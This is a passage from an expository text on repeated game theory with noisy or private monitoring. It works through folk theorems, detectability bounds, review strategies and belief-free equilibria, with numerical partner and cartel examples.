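The partners in the complaint example face the same problem. If A had to compensate B after every complaint, A would have more reason to cooperate, but B would profit from complaints and so have more reason to defect. A complaint is equally strong evidence against both partners, so they can deter defection only if both lose when one occurs.

Now suppose customers also say whose work they are complaining about, though they sometimes blame the wrong partner. The total probability of a complaint is the same as before.

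| | No complaint | Complaint about A | Complaint about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only A defects | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Only B defects | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The partners can now use fines, as in a similar example by Wolitzky. Whenever a customer complains about one partner, that partner pays the other 10. Defecting adds 0.1 to the probability of having to pay, so it raises the expected fine by 1, which cancels the gain. Honest partners sometimes pay too, but on average they receive as much as they pay, so each still gets 3 per round. If a partner refuses to pay, both defect for ever. Paying is worthwhile if losing 2 in every later round is at least as bad as losing 10 today, which requires δ to be at least 5/6. When customers name a partner, each partner's payoff therefore rises from 2 to 3 per round, and the required δ falls from 10/11 to 5/6.

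Cartels have used payments of this kind. Stigler reported that legal cartels often inspect their members' output and redistribute the gains and losses when someone departs from the quota. The method is risky for illegal cartels because the payments and output records are evidence that the authorities can find.

Players who cannot pay each other can use future play instead. After a complaint about A, they can switch to a plan that is slightly better for B and slightly worse for A. Very patient players need only tiny changes in their average payoffs. A fine of 10 corresponds to a change of about 0.1 at δ = 0.99 and about 0.01 at δ = 0.999. In the running example, having A cooperate while B defects is an uneven exchange, because A loses 3 and B gains only 1. But if the players aim slightly below 3 each, they have room to shift such small amounts from one to the other with almost no loss in total.

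The proof of the general result makes this precise by rounding off the corners of the set of feasible payoffs. A small enough piece of a curved boundary is almost straight, so a small step sideways barely leaves the set. Halving 1 − δ halves the required step but reduces the distance by which it overshoots the curve to about a quarter. With enough patience, the overshoot is small enough that the players can correct it without leaving the set.

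*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) used this idea to extend the folk theorem to noisy public signals. Its main condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. The precise version has two parts, both about tables like the one above.

Individual full rank holds for a player if the player's actions have linearly independent rows of signal probabilities, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. Each row gives the signal probabilities for one action, with the other players' actions held fixed. Under this condition, the player can't switch to another action or a random mixture of actions without changing the signal probabilities. Anonymous complaints meet the condition because the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are independent. The condition is enough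 to deter deviations if the players can use rewards and punishments of any size, but it does not prevent waste.

Pairwise full rank puts the rows of two players together. The row for the assigned actions appears twice, once for each player, and the condition holds if this repetition is the only dependence between the rows. With two actions each, three independent rows must remain:

| | Anonymous complaints | Complaints that name a partner |
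|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Only A defects | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) |
| Only B defects | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) |

The rows in the middle column fail the condition because the last two are identical. Changing the probabilities wouldn't help, since three rows with only two entries each can't all be independent, so the condition requires at least three signals. The rows on the right are independent, so the partners can tell A's defections from B's on average, though never with certainty in a single round.

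If pairwise full rank holds for all efficient combinations of actions, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Holding players down to their minmax payoffs also requires individual full rank for the actions used in the punishments. In the running example, mutual defection already gives the minmax payoff, so meeting the second requirement makes no further outcomes possible.

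The theorem also explains the earlier losses, as its three authors argue in a passage quoted in *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), a summary of their paper. The partners in the example by Radner and colleagues choose among many levels of effort but see only success or failure, too few signals to tell their deviations apart. The price wars in Green and Porter's model are wasteful only because the equilibria treat all firms alike. If the firms may treat one another even slightly differently, the folk theorem holds again.

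The conditions require only that the rows be independent, even if they differ very little. Suppose a defection by A raises the probability of a complaint about A from 0.05 to 0.051. The fine must then be 1,000 instead of 10, and δ must be at least 0.998 for the partners to pay it. The theorem fixes the quality of the signals and then lets δ approach 1. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) instead derives a bound that links signal quality and δ.

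### When better information helps

Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that better public information can only enlarge what the players can achieve in equilibria where they do not randomise. One signal is better than another if the players could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, a definition that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell.

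For example, a signal that produces a complaint with probability 0.1 when both partners cooperate and 0.5 after one defection is better than a signal with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose partners with the better signal use a public random draw to act on only 32.5% of complaints, and to treat 7.5% of the rounds without a complaint as if there had been one. They then act on a complaint with probability 0.1 × 0.325 + 0.9 × 0.075 = 0.1 if both cooperate, and 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.2 after one defection. They can therefore copy any equilibrium that the worse signal allows. Without the added noise, their best symmetric payoff rises from 2 to 2.75.

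Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in this way. Suppose complaints occur with probability 0.1 after cooperation and 0.5 after defection, while a rarer signal occurs with probabilities 0.01 and 0.1. The rarer signal gives fewer false alarms but misses more defections, and neither signal is a noisy version of the other. The best symmetric payoff is 2.89 with the rarer signal and 2.75 with complaints, but cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.85 with the rarer signal and only 0.59 with complaints. Partners with a δ of 0.9 would therefore prefer the rarer signal, while partners with a δ of 0.7 could cooperate only by using complaints.

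## How much patience can make up for poor information

The bound by Sugaya and Wolitzky shows how much patience weak signals require at a minimum. In every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy signals,

gain from a deviation ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

If the right-hand side is smaller than what a player could gain by deviating, no equilibrium can produce that pattern of play.

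### The terms of the bound

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, in which round t has the weight (1 − δ)δ^(t−1). With δ = 0.9, the first round counts for 10%, the second for 9%, and the third for 8.1%. If two partners in the running example cooperate for ten rounds and then defect forever, mutual cooperation has a discounted frequency of 65% at the same δ, and mutual defection 35%. Sugaya and Wolitzky call these discounted frequencies the occupation measure.

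The gain is the amount that a deviation would add to a player's average payoff if nobody reacted to it. The strategy calls for cooperation in 65% of rounds, and a partner who defects in all of them gains 1 each time, so the gain here is 0.65. The payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies from round to round in equilibrium. It is about 0.91 here, because the payoff is 3 in 65% of rounds and 1 in the rest.

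Detectability measures how strongly a deviation changes the signals. For each signal, take the change in its probability, square it, and divide by the probability when nobody deviates. The sum over all signals is the χ²-divergence ("chi-squared divergence"), a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If a defection raises the probability of a complaint from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of no complaint falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and detectability is

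(0.1)²/0.1 + (0.1)²/0.9 = 0.1 + 0.011 = 0.111.

Almost all of this comes from the complaint, because a change of 0.1 is large for a rare signal and small for a common one.

Now suppose the partners with anonymous complaints always take the same action as each other, and let x be the discounted frequency of cooperation. Defecting whenever they should cooperate gains x. Detectability is 0.111x, since this deviation changes nothing in the rounds when both defect anyway, and the payoff variance is 4x(1 − x). The bound then simplifies to

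1 − x ≥ 2.25 × (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 10/11, the partners must therefore spend at least 22.5% of the time in mutual defection, and each can average at most 2.55. Below a δ of about 0.69, they can't cooperate at all. The next table shows this threshold for other signals and compares it with the patience that the best symmetric equilibrium actually requires.

| Complaint if both cooperate | Complaint after one defection | Detectability | Lowest δ allowed by the bound | Lowest δ in a symmetric equilibrium |
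|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.78 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.90 | none |

The bound is a necessary condition, and in this game it is loose. It depends on how much information the signals carry but not on whether they show who deviated. As δ approaches 1, the bound allows payoffs close to 3, but partners who see only anonymous complaints can't get more than 2 in any symmetric equilibrium.

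### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with what Sugaya and Wolitzky call the blind game, in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and privately tells each player what to do in each round, while the players see none of them. The mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game by giving each player the instructions that their strategy would have produced. The players still want to obey, because they know less than in the original game and so have fewer ways to deviate profitably. Any bound on the blind game therefore applies to the original game and to every other game with the same signals, whether monitoring is public (all the players see the signals) or private (each player sees only some of them).

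The next step concerns a single round. To deter a defection, the player's promised payoff must depend on the signal. For each signal, consider the relative amount by which a defection lowers its probability. In the complaint example, this is 1/9 for no complaint (from 0.9 to 0.8) and −1 for a complaint (from 0.1 to 0.2). These numbers average 0, and their variance is the detectability, 0.111. What a defector loses in promised payoffs is the covariance between these numbers and the promises. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the loss is at most

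√(detectability × variance of the promised payoff).

At δ = 10/11, the partners promised each other 2 after no complaint and 1 after a complaint. These promises have a variance of 0.09, so a defection can lower the average promise by at most √(0.111 × 0.09) = 0.1. It lowers the average by exactly that much, from 1.9 to 1.8, which just offsets the gain from defecting. When signals are less informative, the promises must vary more to offset the same gain.

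The last step adds up this variation over time. The players could make one round very important by letting the rest of the game depend on its signal, but they can't do this for every round. Each round with a temptation adds new variation to the promised payoffs, and the players can keep these promises only if their actual payoffs later vary as much. Sugaya and Wolitzky split the variance of the promised payoff into the part already settled before a round and the part that the round's signal adds. They add up the new parts with discounting and find that the squared gain divided by detectability can't exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the payoff variance, which gives the bound after taking square roots.

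Earlier results limited the incentives in each round separately and allowed them to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), the expected number of rounds. The new bound grows only with the square root of that number. If the expected length of a game rises from 100 rounds to 10,000, the new bound allows the largest gain that the players can deter to rise about tenfold, while the older limits allowed a hundredfold rise.

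The bound requires that every possible signal can occur whatever the players do. This excludes perfect monitoring, where a defection produces a signal that never appears when everyone cooperates, so calculating detectability would mean dividing by zero. It also excludes the accountant who catches a tenth of all defections and never raises a false alarm, because the alarm never occurs when everyone cooperates. Perfect monitoring also needs no variation in payoffs, because the players never have to carry out the punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky treat perfect monitoring as a limiting case, in which detectability grows without limit as false alarms become rarer.

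### When enough information is enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse. Roughly, cooperation is impossible if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, and possible if it is much larger. For example, raising δ from 0.98 to 0.99 halves 1 − δ, so it can compensate for deviations becoming half as detectable.

The converse has stricter assumptions than the bound. All players must see the same signals, which must include separate evidence about each player, with independent noise. Complaints that name a partner would qualify if those about A and those about B arrived independently. Separate evidence lets the players punish or reward one partner without disturbing the other's incentives. A more general version replaces this assumption with a condition similar to the rank conditions for public signals. The players' payoffs must also be able to vary independently. The theorem covers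 payoffs at least as good as some mixture of stage-game Nash equilibria, except those very close to the edge of what is feasible.

Finally, signals must not be too rare compared with 1 − δ. A signal that appears once in a million rounds could be excellent evidence, but the punishment attached to it would have to be enormous, and players with a δ of 0.99 don't have enough at stake in the future to be punished that severely.

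The gap between "much smaller" and "much larger" can be wide. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculated it for a prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, in which each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. For both players to average 0.9, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be at least 2, and a ratio of about 339 is enough. Their results leave open whether both players can average 0.9 at ratios in between.

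### Why shorter rounds can destroy cooperation

The discount factor δ depends on how long a round lasts. Someone who values a payoff a year from now at 90% of one today has a δ of 0.991 if rounds last a month and 0.9997 if they last a day. With perfect monitoring, shorter rounds help cooperation just as greater patience does, because a defector has less time to profit before the others react.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that this equivalence fails when signals are noisy. They compared the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter rounds, and faster reporting of the signals. A lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but when the rate is already low, shorter rounds and faster reporting always make less cooperation possible.

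The ratio of detectability to 1 − δ helps to explain the difference. Suppose the probability of a complaint in a monthly round is 0.1 if both partners cooperate and 0.2 if one defects, and that δ is 0.99. The ratio is 0.111/0.01, or about 11. If rounds become a tenth as long, δ rises to 0.999, but the probabilities fall to about 0.01 and 0.02. The ratio is then 0.010/0.001, or about 10, because each round brings only about a tenth of the evidence. If the partners had reached the same δ by becoming more patient, the ratio would have risen to 111.

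Since shorter rounds leave the ratio almost unchanged, whether cooperation survives depends on other features of the signals. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* describes how Abreu and colleagues distinguished good news from bad news. Complaints are bad news because they arrive more often after a defection. Even in a very short round, a complaint is about twice as likely after a defection, so the partners can still average about 2 each.

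Praise is good news, because it arrives more often when both partners cooperate. The partners can't punish each other for receiving praise, so they have to punish each other when none arrives. Suppose praise arrives at random moments, and the probability of a month without any is 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. The formula for the best symmetric payoff, 3 − a/(b − a), gives the following results, where a is the probability of a round without praise if both cooperate and b is the probability if one defects.

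| Length of a round | No praise if both cooperate (a) | No praise if one defects (b) | Best symmetric payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Half a month | 0.32 | 0.71 | 2.19 |
| A quarter of a month | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1 (no cooperation) |

In a short round, praise is unlikely even if both partners cooperate, so its absence is weak evidence of a defection. As with complaints, greater patience doesn't raise the payoff. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that equilibria that treat the partners differently may still allow some cooperation here.

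Slower reporting helps for a related reason. Suppose the accountant keeps all complaints and earnings secret for two rounds and then reports them together. The partners can choose to punish only if both rounds produced a complaint, which happens by chance 1% of the time. One defection raises this to 2%, so the punishment must cost each partner 100 to deter it. False alarms then cost 0.01 × 100 = 1 every two rounds, or 0.5 per round, and each partner gets about 2.5 instead of 2. A single punishment deters defections in both rounds because neither partner knows whether the other round has already produced a complaint. However, the partners need a δ of about 0.986 instead of 0.91 to have enough to lose.

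Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that sell the same product and see only its market price. The price depends on the firms' total output and moves randomly, but without jumps. As the firms become able to change their output more often, their best possible profits fall to the level of ordinary competition.

Suppose the firms shorten their rounds by a factor of 100. A firm that overproduces for one round now gains only a hundredth as much. To keep the number of price wars per year constant, the probability of a false alarm in each round would have to fall by a factor of 100. But the average price over a short period is much noisier, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that this probability falls roughly with the square root of the round's length, so here only by a factor of about ten. The firms would therefore start about ten times as many price wars per year, and with short enough rounds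 these wars cancel all the gains from collusion.

In the numerical example, each firm earns 0.111 under competition and would earn 0.125, or 12.5% more, under perfect collusion. With an interest rate of 10% a year and 100 output decisions a year, collusion raises profits by at most 1.5%. Very long rounds also limit collusion, because a firm can cheat for a long time before anyone reacts, so an intermediate length is best.

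Payments between the firms do not help, for the same reason that they fail with anonymous complaints. When Sannikov and Skrzypacz add up the two firms' incentives, the payments cancel out, and only punishments that hurt the firms jointly remain. But if one firm is already producing at full capacity, it can't lower the price any further, so payments can discipline the other firm.

The cartel for lysine, an amino acid, first tried and failed to agree on a target price. Its members then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and companies that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out, this gave the cartel separate evidence about each company, pooled over a month.

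### Large groups

Each member of a large group has only a small influence on any overall result. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), each member's action leads to an individual outcome with some random error. These errors are independent across members, and the public signal depends only on the individual outcomes.

Without such errors, the size of the group might not matter. If everyone learns after each round whether all members cooperated, a single defection changes the signal in a group of any size. But if each member fails by accident 1% of the time, the chance that none of the others fails in a group of 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, so one member's defection almost never changes the signal.

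Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the signal's information by its channel capacity C, a concept from communication theory. It is the largest amount by which the signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the members' outcomes. A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, however large the group. In a group of N members, the average gain from deviating can be at most

constant × √[ δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ],

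where the constant depends on the range of payoffs and the size of the random errors. The derivation combines the earlier bound with the fact that N members with independent errors have to share the signal's total information. At a given δ, the number of bits needed for cooperation therefore grows in proportion to the group.

A market price or the total catch from a fishery provides about the same amount of information however many people participate, so larger groups need more patience. Online ratings provide more information as the group grows, because each seller has their own rating. Information also grows with the group when members meet in random pairs, but the difficulty is spreading it through the group.

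The limit is close to the best possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if a group audits some members at random in each round and publishes their outcomes, cooperation is possible when 1 − δ is small compared with C/(N log N), which differs from the limit only by the factor log N. A group can therefore do well with little information per member if it punishes only the members who fail an audit.

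Punishing everyone together works much worse. To adapt the running example, suppose each member gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, and gains 1 by defecting. A cooperator has a bad result 10% of the time and a defector 90% of the time. If too many members have bad results in a round, everyone defects forever. The table shows the threshold for "too many" that requires the least patience, and gives δ as an expected number of rounds.

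| Members | Bad results that end cooperation | Chance of a false alarm per round | Expected rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 157 | about 1 in 75 million | about 2 billion |

In the group of 1,000, about 100 members have bad results by chance in each round. If the group set its threshold just above 100, it would often punish everyone when nobody had defected, and one more defection would barely change the probability of punishment. A defection raises that probability by a large proportion only if the threshold is so high that the group almost never reaches it, and the punishment must then be enormous to deter defection. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the patience needed for collective punishment grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group.

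If the group can see who had the bad results, it can fine each of those members 1.25 and share the money among the others. Defecting raises the probability of a fine by 0.8, so it costs the defector 1 on average, which cancels the gain. If cooperation ends when someone refuses to pay, a δ of about 0.39 is enough in a group of any size. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Quebec's maple syrup federation, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and punishes offenders individually by fining them, seizing their syrup and ultimately taking their farms.

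### Judging many rounds together

Players with weak signals could also wait and judge many rounds together. Roy Radner developed this idea, called review strategies, in the 1980s. The players cooperate for a fixed number of rounds, count the bad signals, and punish only if there were too many.

Suppose partners pass a review if there are at most 15 complaints in 100 rounds. Partners who always cooperate expect 10 complaints and fail 4% of the time. If one partner always defects, they expect 20 complaints and still pass 13% of the time. With 400 rounds and a limit of 57 complaints, each of these errors happens less than 1% of the time.

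For partners who discount the future, however, a review must come soon enough for them to care about it. With δ = 0.99, that is within about 100 rounds. The number of complaints then typically varies by about 3, and the chance that one extra complaint decides the result is at most about 13%. With δ = 0.9999, the partners can wait 10,000 rounds, but the number of complaints varies by about 30, and the chance that one extra complaint decides the result falls to about 1.3%. The future is 100 times as important, but each complaint is only a tenth as likely to matter, so the incentive grows tenfold. Sugaya and Wolitzky use this reasoning to explain the square root in their bound.

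Reviews also fail if the players can see the running count. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe what happens when two firms agree to judge two rounds together but see the price after the first. If it is high, each firm can safely overproduce in the second round. If it is low, both will cut output to avoid a price war. Each firm therefore expects its rival to help make up for a low first price, so it overproduces from the start. In the complaint example, partners who see each complaint as it arrives can't raise their payoff above 2 by counting, because that limit applies to every symmetric rule based on public signals. The accountant's two-round report raised it to 2.5 only because the partners learned nothing between the rounds.

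### Testing before punishing

Capitaine and colleagues use modern statistical tests to check whether players keep to an agreed mixed action. If play fails a test, all players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Anti-doping agencies similarly compare an athlete's blood values over time with natural variation.

One version tests the players after every round. Each player has a score that starts at 1. The others use the player's past behaviour to estimate how likely the observed action was. They divide that estimate by the probability with which the player had promised to take the action, and multiply the score by the result. An honest player's expected score never rises, so the chance that the score ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ. Two players who accept a 5% chance of ever punishing by mistake therefore punish when either score reaches 40 (2/0.05).

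Suppose a player promised to cooperate with probability 0.9 but defects half the time. Once the others have a good estimate of the player's actual defection rate, each defection multiplies the score by 5 and each cooperation by 0.56. The score then rises from 1 to 40 in about 7 rounds. If the player defects 15% of the time, the same rise takes about 300 rounds. Even smaller deviations may go unnoticed for much longer, but the player also gains less from them.

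Deviations are guaranteed to be detected only if the deviating player uses one fixed mixture throughout. A player with a long honest record has a score well below 1, and so could cheat for some time before being detected. For the same reason, the strategies form only an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which a player could gain a little by deviating. They are not subgame-perfect, because a player may gain more by deviating after some histories.

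The other version divides the game into blocks of equal length. At the end of each block, the players compare how often each action occurred with the promised probabilities, and punish if the difference is too large. They count only the actions in that block, so nobody can build up credit from one block to the next. Within a block, a player can still play the most profitable actions first, but a patient player gains little from this.

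| | Continuous test | Test in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| False punishment | Probability over the whole game stays below a chosen limit | Certain to happen eventually if the players randomise, though usually late |
| Missed deviations | Finite expected detection time for deviations above a chosen size | A player who passes a block's test can have gained only a little in it |
| Deviations covered | Only a fixed mixture, kept up throughout | All |
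| Equilibrium | Approximate Nash | Approximately subgame-perfect, except after improbable histories |

Testing in blocks is certain to produce a false punishment eventually, because each block carries the same small risk and the blocks never end. Capitaine and colleagues show that the punishment usually comes so late that patient players lose little, but they suggest the continuous test for players who care about fairness or dislike risk.

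Both versions require very patient players. Suppose two players have two actions each, and the block test should come within 10% of the target payoffs and leave no deviation that gains more than 10% of the payoff range. Capitaine and colleagues' formula then gives a block length of about 1.1 million rounds, and δ must be high enough that the game's expected length is at least 180 million rounds. These numbers come from worst-case guarantees, so shorter blocks may work in practice.

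## When each player sees a different signal

Partners who both hear of every complaint know when a punishment starts, even if the complaint was a mistake. Two firms that each see only their own sales have no such common starting point. Suppose each player in the running example privately gets a good or bad signal about the rival's last move. The signal is wrong with probability ε, and the two players' errors are independent. As with complaints, a player's earnings contain no further information. Grim trigger, which works when actions are visible, doesn't work at all here, even if ε is 0.01 and both players are almost perfectly informed.

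### Why nobody punishes

Suppose both players follow grim trigger, and A gets a bad signal after the first round. A is certain that B cooperated, because grim trigger starts with cooperation, so A concludes that the signal was wrong, however rare errors are. A also knows that B has probably received a good signal, because A cooperated. Since errors are independent, A's bad signal does not change that estimate. B will therefore almost certainly cooperate in the second round, whichever signal A saw. If A prefers to cooperate after a good signal, A must also prefer to cooperate after a bad one. B reasons in the same way, so neither player ever punishes, and both can defect without losing anything.

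Hitoshi Matsushima published this result in *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024) gives a general version. It assumes that errors are independent, that every signal can occur after every action, and that the stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. If the players also do not randomise in the repeated game, and ignore information that has no bearing on what the rival has seen or will do, they play the stage-game equilibrium in every round, however patient they are and however accurate their signals. Signals from the first round can't affect later behaviour, so each player does what is best in that round. The same argument then applies to each later round.

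In Green and Porter's model, firms start a price war after a low price even though they know nobody cheated, because each expects the others to react to that price too. When signals are private and independent, a player who punishes can't count on the others to do the same.

Grim trigger can work again if the players' errors usually coincide. Suppose each player's signal is wrong 1.5% of the time, and in two thirds of these cases the rival's signal is wrong too. After a bad signal in the first round, A still believes that B cooperated, but now sees only a one-in-three chance that B will cooperate again. Under the conditions that Bhaskar and Obara (2000) derive in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, players with a δ of 0.5 can then both start by cooperating and punish after a bad signal. The paper also shows that this is impossible when errors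 are independent.

### Starting with some doubt

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, consider two traders who send each other lychees and mangoes. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and neither trader can see what the other sent. If both are certain to send good fruit, each will blame the journey for any bad fruit that arrives. Bhaskar and van Damme conclude that "cooperation requires defection", because receiving bad fruit is evidence against the sender only if traders sometimes send it.

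Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, used this kind of doubt to show that nearly full cooperation is possible in some prisoner's dilemmas. Before the game, each player secretly chooses between two plans at random, following grim trigger with probability π and always defecting otherwise. The players will choose at random only if both plans are equally good for them. Without errors, a player whose rival follows grim trigger gains (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) in total by following it too instead of always defecting. If the rival always defects, grim trigger loses 1, because the player gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round. The plans are equally good when

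π × (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) = 1 − π, which gives π = (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.4, π is 0.75, and independent errors with a probability of 1% raise it to about 0.78. A player who believes that the rival is still cooperating with a probability above 0.78 prefers to follow grim trigger, and one with a lower estimate prefers to defect. The updating formulas by Bhaskar and Obara give these estimates for a player who has cooperated so far:

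| What the player has seen | Probability that the rival will cooperate next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 78% |
| A good signal in the first round | 99% |
| A bad signal in the first round | 3% |
| A bad signal after many good ones | 49% |

A bad signal in the first round probably means that the rival chose to defect from the start. If the bad signal comes after many good ones, that explanation is no longer plausible. Sekiguchi (2000) explains in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* why punishing is still worthwhile. The latest signal may be wrong, or the rival may have received a wrong signal one round earlier and already begun to punish. Each explanation requires one error, so they are equally likely. The probability that the rival is still cooperating is therefore below one half, and the player does best to defect.

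Each player averages about 2.40 in this equilibrium. If only one signal in a thousand is wrong and δ is 0.35, players choose grim trigger with probability 0.93 and average about 2.82.

Greater patience is an obstacle here. At δ = 0.9 and with 1% errors, π is only about 0.07, so a player with a 49% chance of facing a cooperative rival would rather go on cooperating than punish. Very patient players solve this by acting like less patient ones. They can play several separate games in rotation and keep the signals from each game apart. With nine games, each is played every ninth round, so a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Alternatively, they can use a public random draw to decide when to forget all earlier signals and start again. If this happens after 56% of rounds, players with a δ of 0.9 face the same incentives as players with a δ of 0.4, and also average 2.40.

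Glenn Ellison devised the rotation of games in 1994 for groups whose members meet a random partner in each round and see only that partner's move. As Wolitzky explains, members can sustain cooperation by defecting forever once anyone defects against them. Defection then spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the person who started it. Because it spreads almost exponentially, the expected number of rounds this takes is only about twice as large for a million members as for a thousand. However, a patient member who meets a defector early on may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread, so the threat isn't credible without some further device.

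Sekiguchi also applied the initial random choice to barter. In his model, traders form a circle, and each consumes what the next trader supplies. A trader who supplies poor goods is punished only when the defection has spread all the way round the circle. With the payoffs of the running example and five traders, the cheat profits for four rounds, so δ must exceed (1/3)^(1/4), or about 0.76. This is the same threshold as for two players who see each defection three rounds late.

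These equilibria require accurate signals, and payoffs approach 3 only as errors become very rare. Bhaskar and Obara extended the result to every two-player prisoner's dilemma and, under further conditions, to games with more players.

### Making the rival indifferent

Players can also avoid Matsushima's problem by making each other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An indifferent player is willing to punish even after a signal that is almost certainly wrong. Michele Piccione used this idea to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma, and Ely and Välimäki (1999) found a simpler construction in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

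Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, works through a version that needs only one round of memory. Adapted to the running example, it has three rules:

- Cooperate in the first round.
- After a good signal, cooperate.
- After a bad signal, defect with probability β = 1/(3δ(1 − 2ε)), and otherwise cooperate.

Suppose B follows these rules and A considers defecting. A gains 1 now, whatever B does in this round. The defection raises the probability that B gets a bad signal from ε to 1 − ε, which is an increase of 1 − 2ε. A bad signal in turn raises the probability that B defects in the next round by β, and B's defection would cost A 3, whatever A does in that round. In today's terms, A therefore expects to lose

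3 × δ × (1 − 2ε) × β = 1,

which exactly cancels the gain. There are no later effects, because B remembers only the latest signal. A is therefore indifferent in every round and after every history, so A is willing to follow the same rules and make B indifferent too.

At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, β is about 0.46. If A defects, the probability that B defects in the next round rises by 0.37. This lowers A's expected payoff in that round by 1.11, which is worth 1 today after discounting.

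Since A is indifferent, A's payoff is the same as from always cooperating. A then gets 3 in the first round. In each later round, B defects with probability εβ, so A gets 3 − 3εβ on average. Weighting the first round by 1 − δ and the rest by δ gives

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × (3 − 3εβ) = 3 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

Each player therefore averages 2.875 when ε = 0.1. This payoff follows from the formula for partners with anonymous public complaints, 3 − a/(b − a), with a = ε and b = 1 − ε. Greater patience does not raise the payoff here either.

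| Probability of a wrong signal (ε) | Lowest δ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 2.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 2.25 |

The lowest δ is the one at which β reaches 1, since a player can't defect with a probability above 1. With no errors and δ = 1/3, the rules are the same as tit-for-tat. More patient players forgive more often. If a third or more of the signals are wrong, even a punishment that is certain to come in the next round is too weak to deter defection.

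Each player has to tune β to the rival's discount factor. With 10% errors, the right value is 0.46 for a rival with a δ of 0.9 and 0.52 for a rival with a δ of 0.8. If A uses 0.46 against a rival with a δ of 0.8, the rival prefers to defect in every round. A rival with a δ of 0.95 would strictly prefer to cooperate in every round, so it would never carry out the punishments that deter A from defecting. Cavounidis and colleagues show that with independent signals, mutual defection is the only possible outcome if strategies must be an equilibrium at all sufficiently high δ.

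Game theorists call such equilibria belief-free because each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the rival has seen. Players therefore do not have to estimate each other's signals, which makes these equilibria much easier to analyse than those based on an initial random choice.

Punishments can also be rarer and longer. Wolitzky presents a construction in which each player is either in a good state and cooperates, or in a bad state and defects. With the running example's payoffs, accurate signals and δ = 0.9, a defection moves the rival from the good state to the bad one with probability 1/18, and cooperation moves the rival back with the same probability. A player whose rival is in the good state averages 3 from then on, and a player whose rival is in the bad state averages 1, whatever moves the player makes. Each player can set the other's average anywhere between 1 and 3 by choosing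 the probability of starting in the bad state. If the signals are slightly inaccurate, these numbers change only slightly.

To give one player a payoff above 3, Olszewski also lets that player defect without consequences in certain rounds, and uses the remaining rounds to give the other player enough reason to cooperate throughout. In the running example, the first player can defect this way in almost two thirds of the rounds. That player then averages nearly 3.67 and the other slightly more than 1.

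### Beyond accurate signals and the prisoner's dilemma

Ely and Välimäki's folk theorem requires patient players and accurate signals. Matsushima (2004) showed in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that the folk theorem holds in a two-player prisoner's dilemma even when signals are inaccurate, provided they are independent. The players divide the game into long review phases, and each player repeats one action throughout a phase. They are indifferent between the two actions only at the start of a phase.

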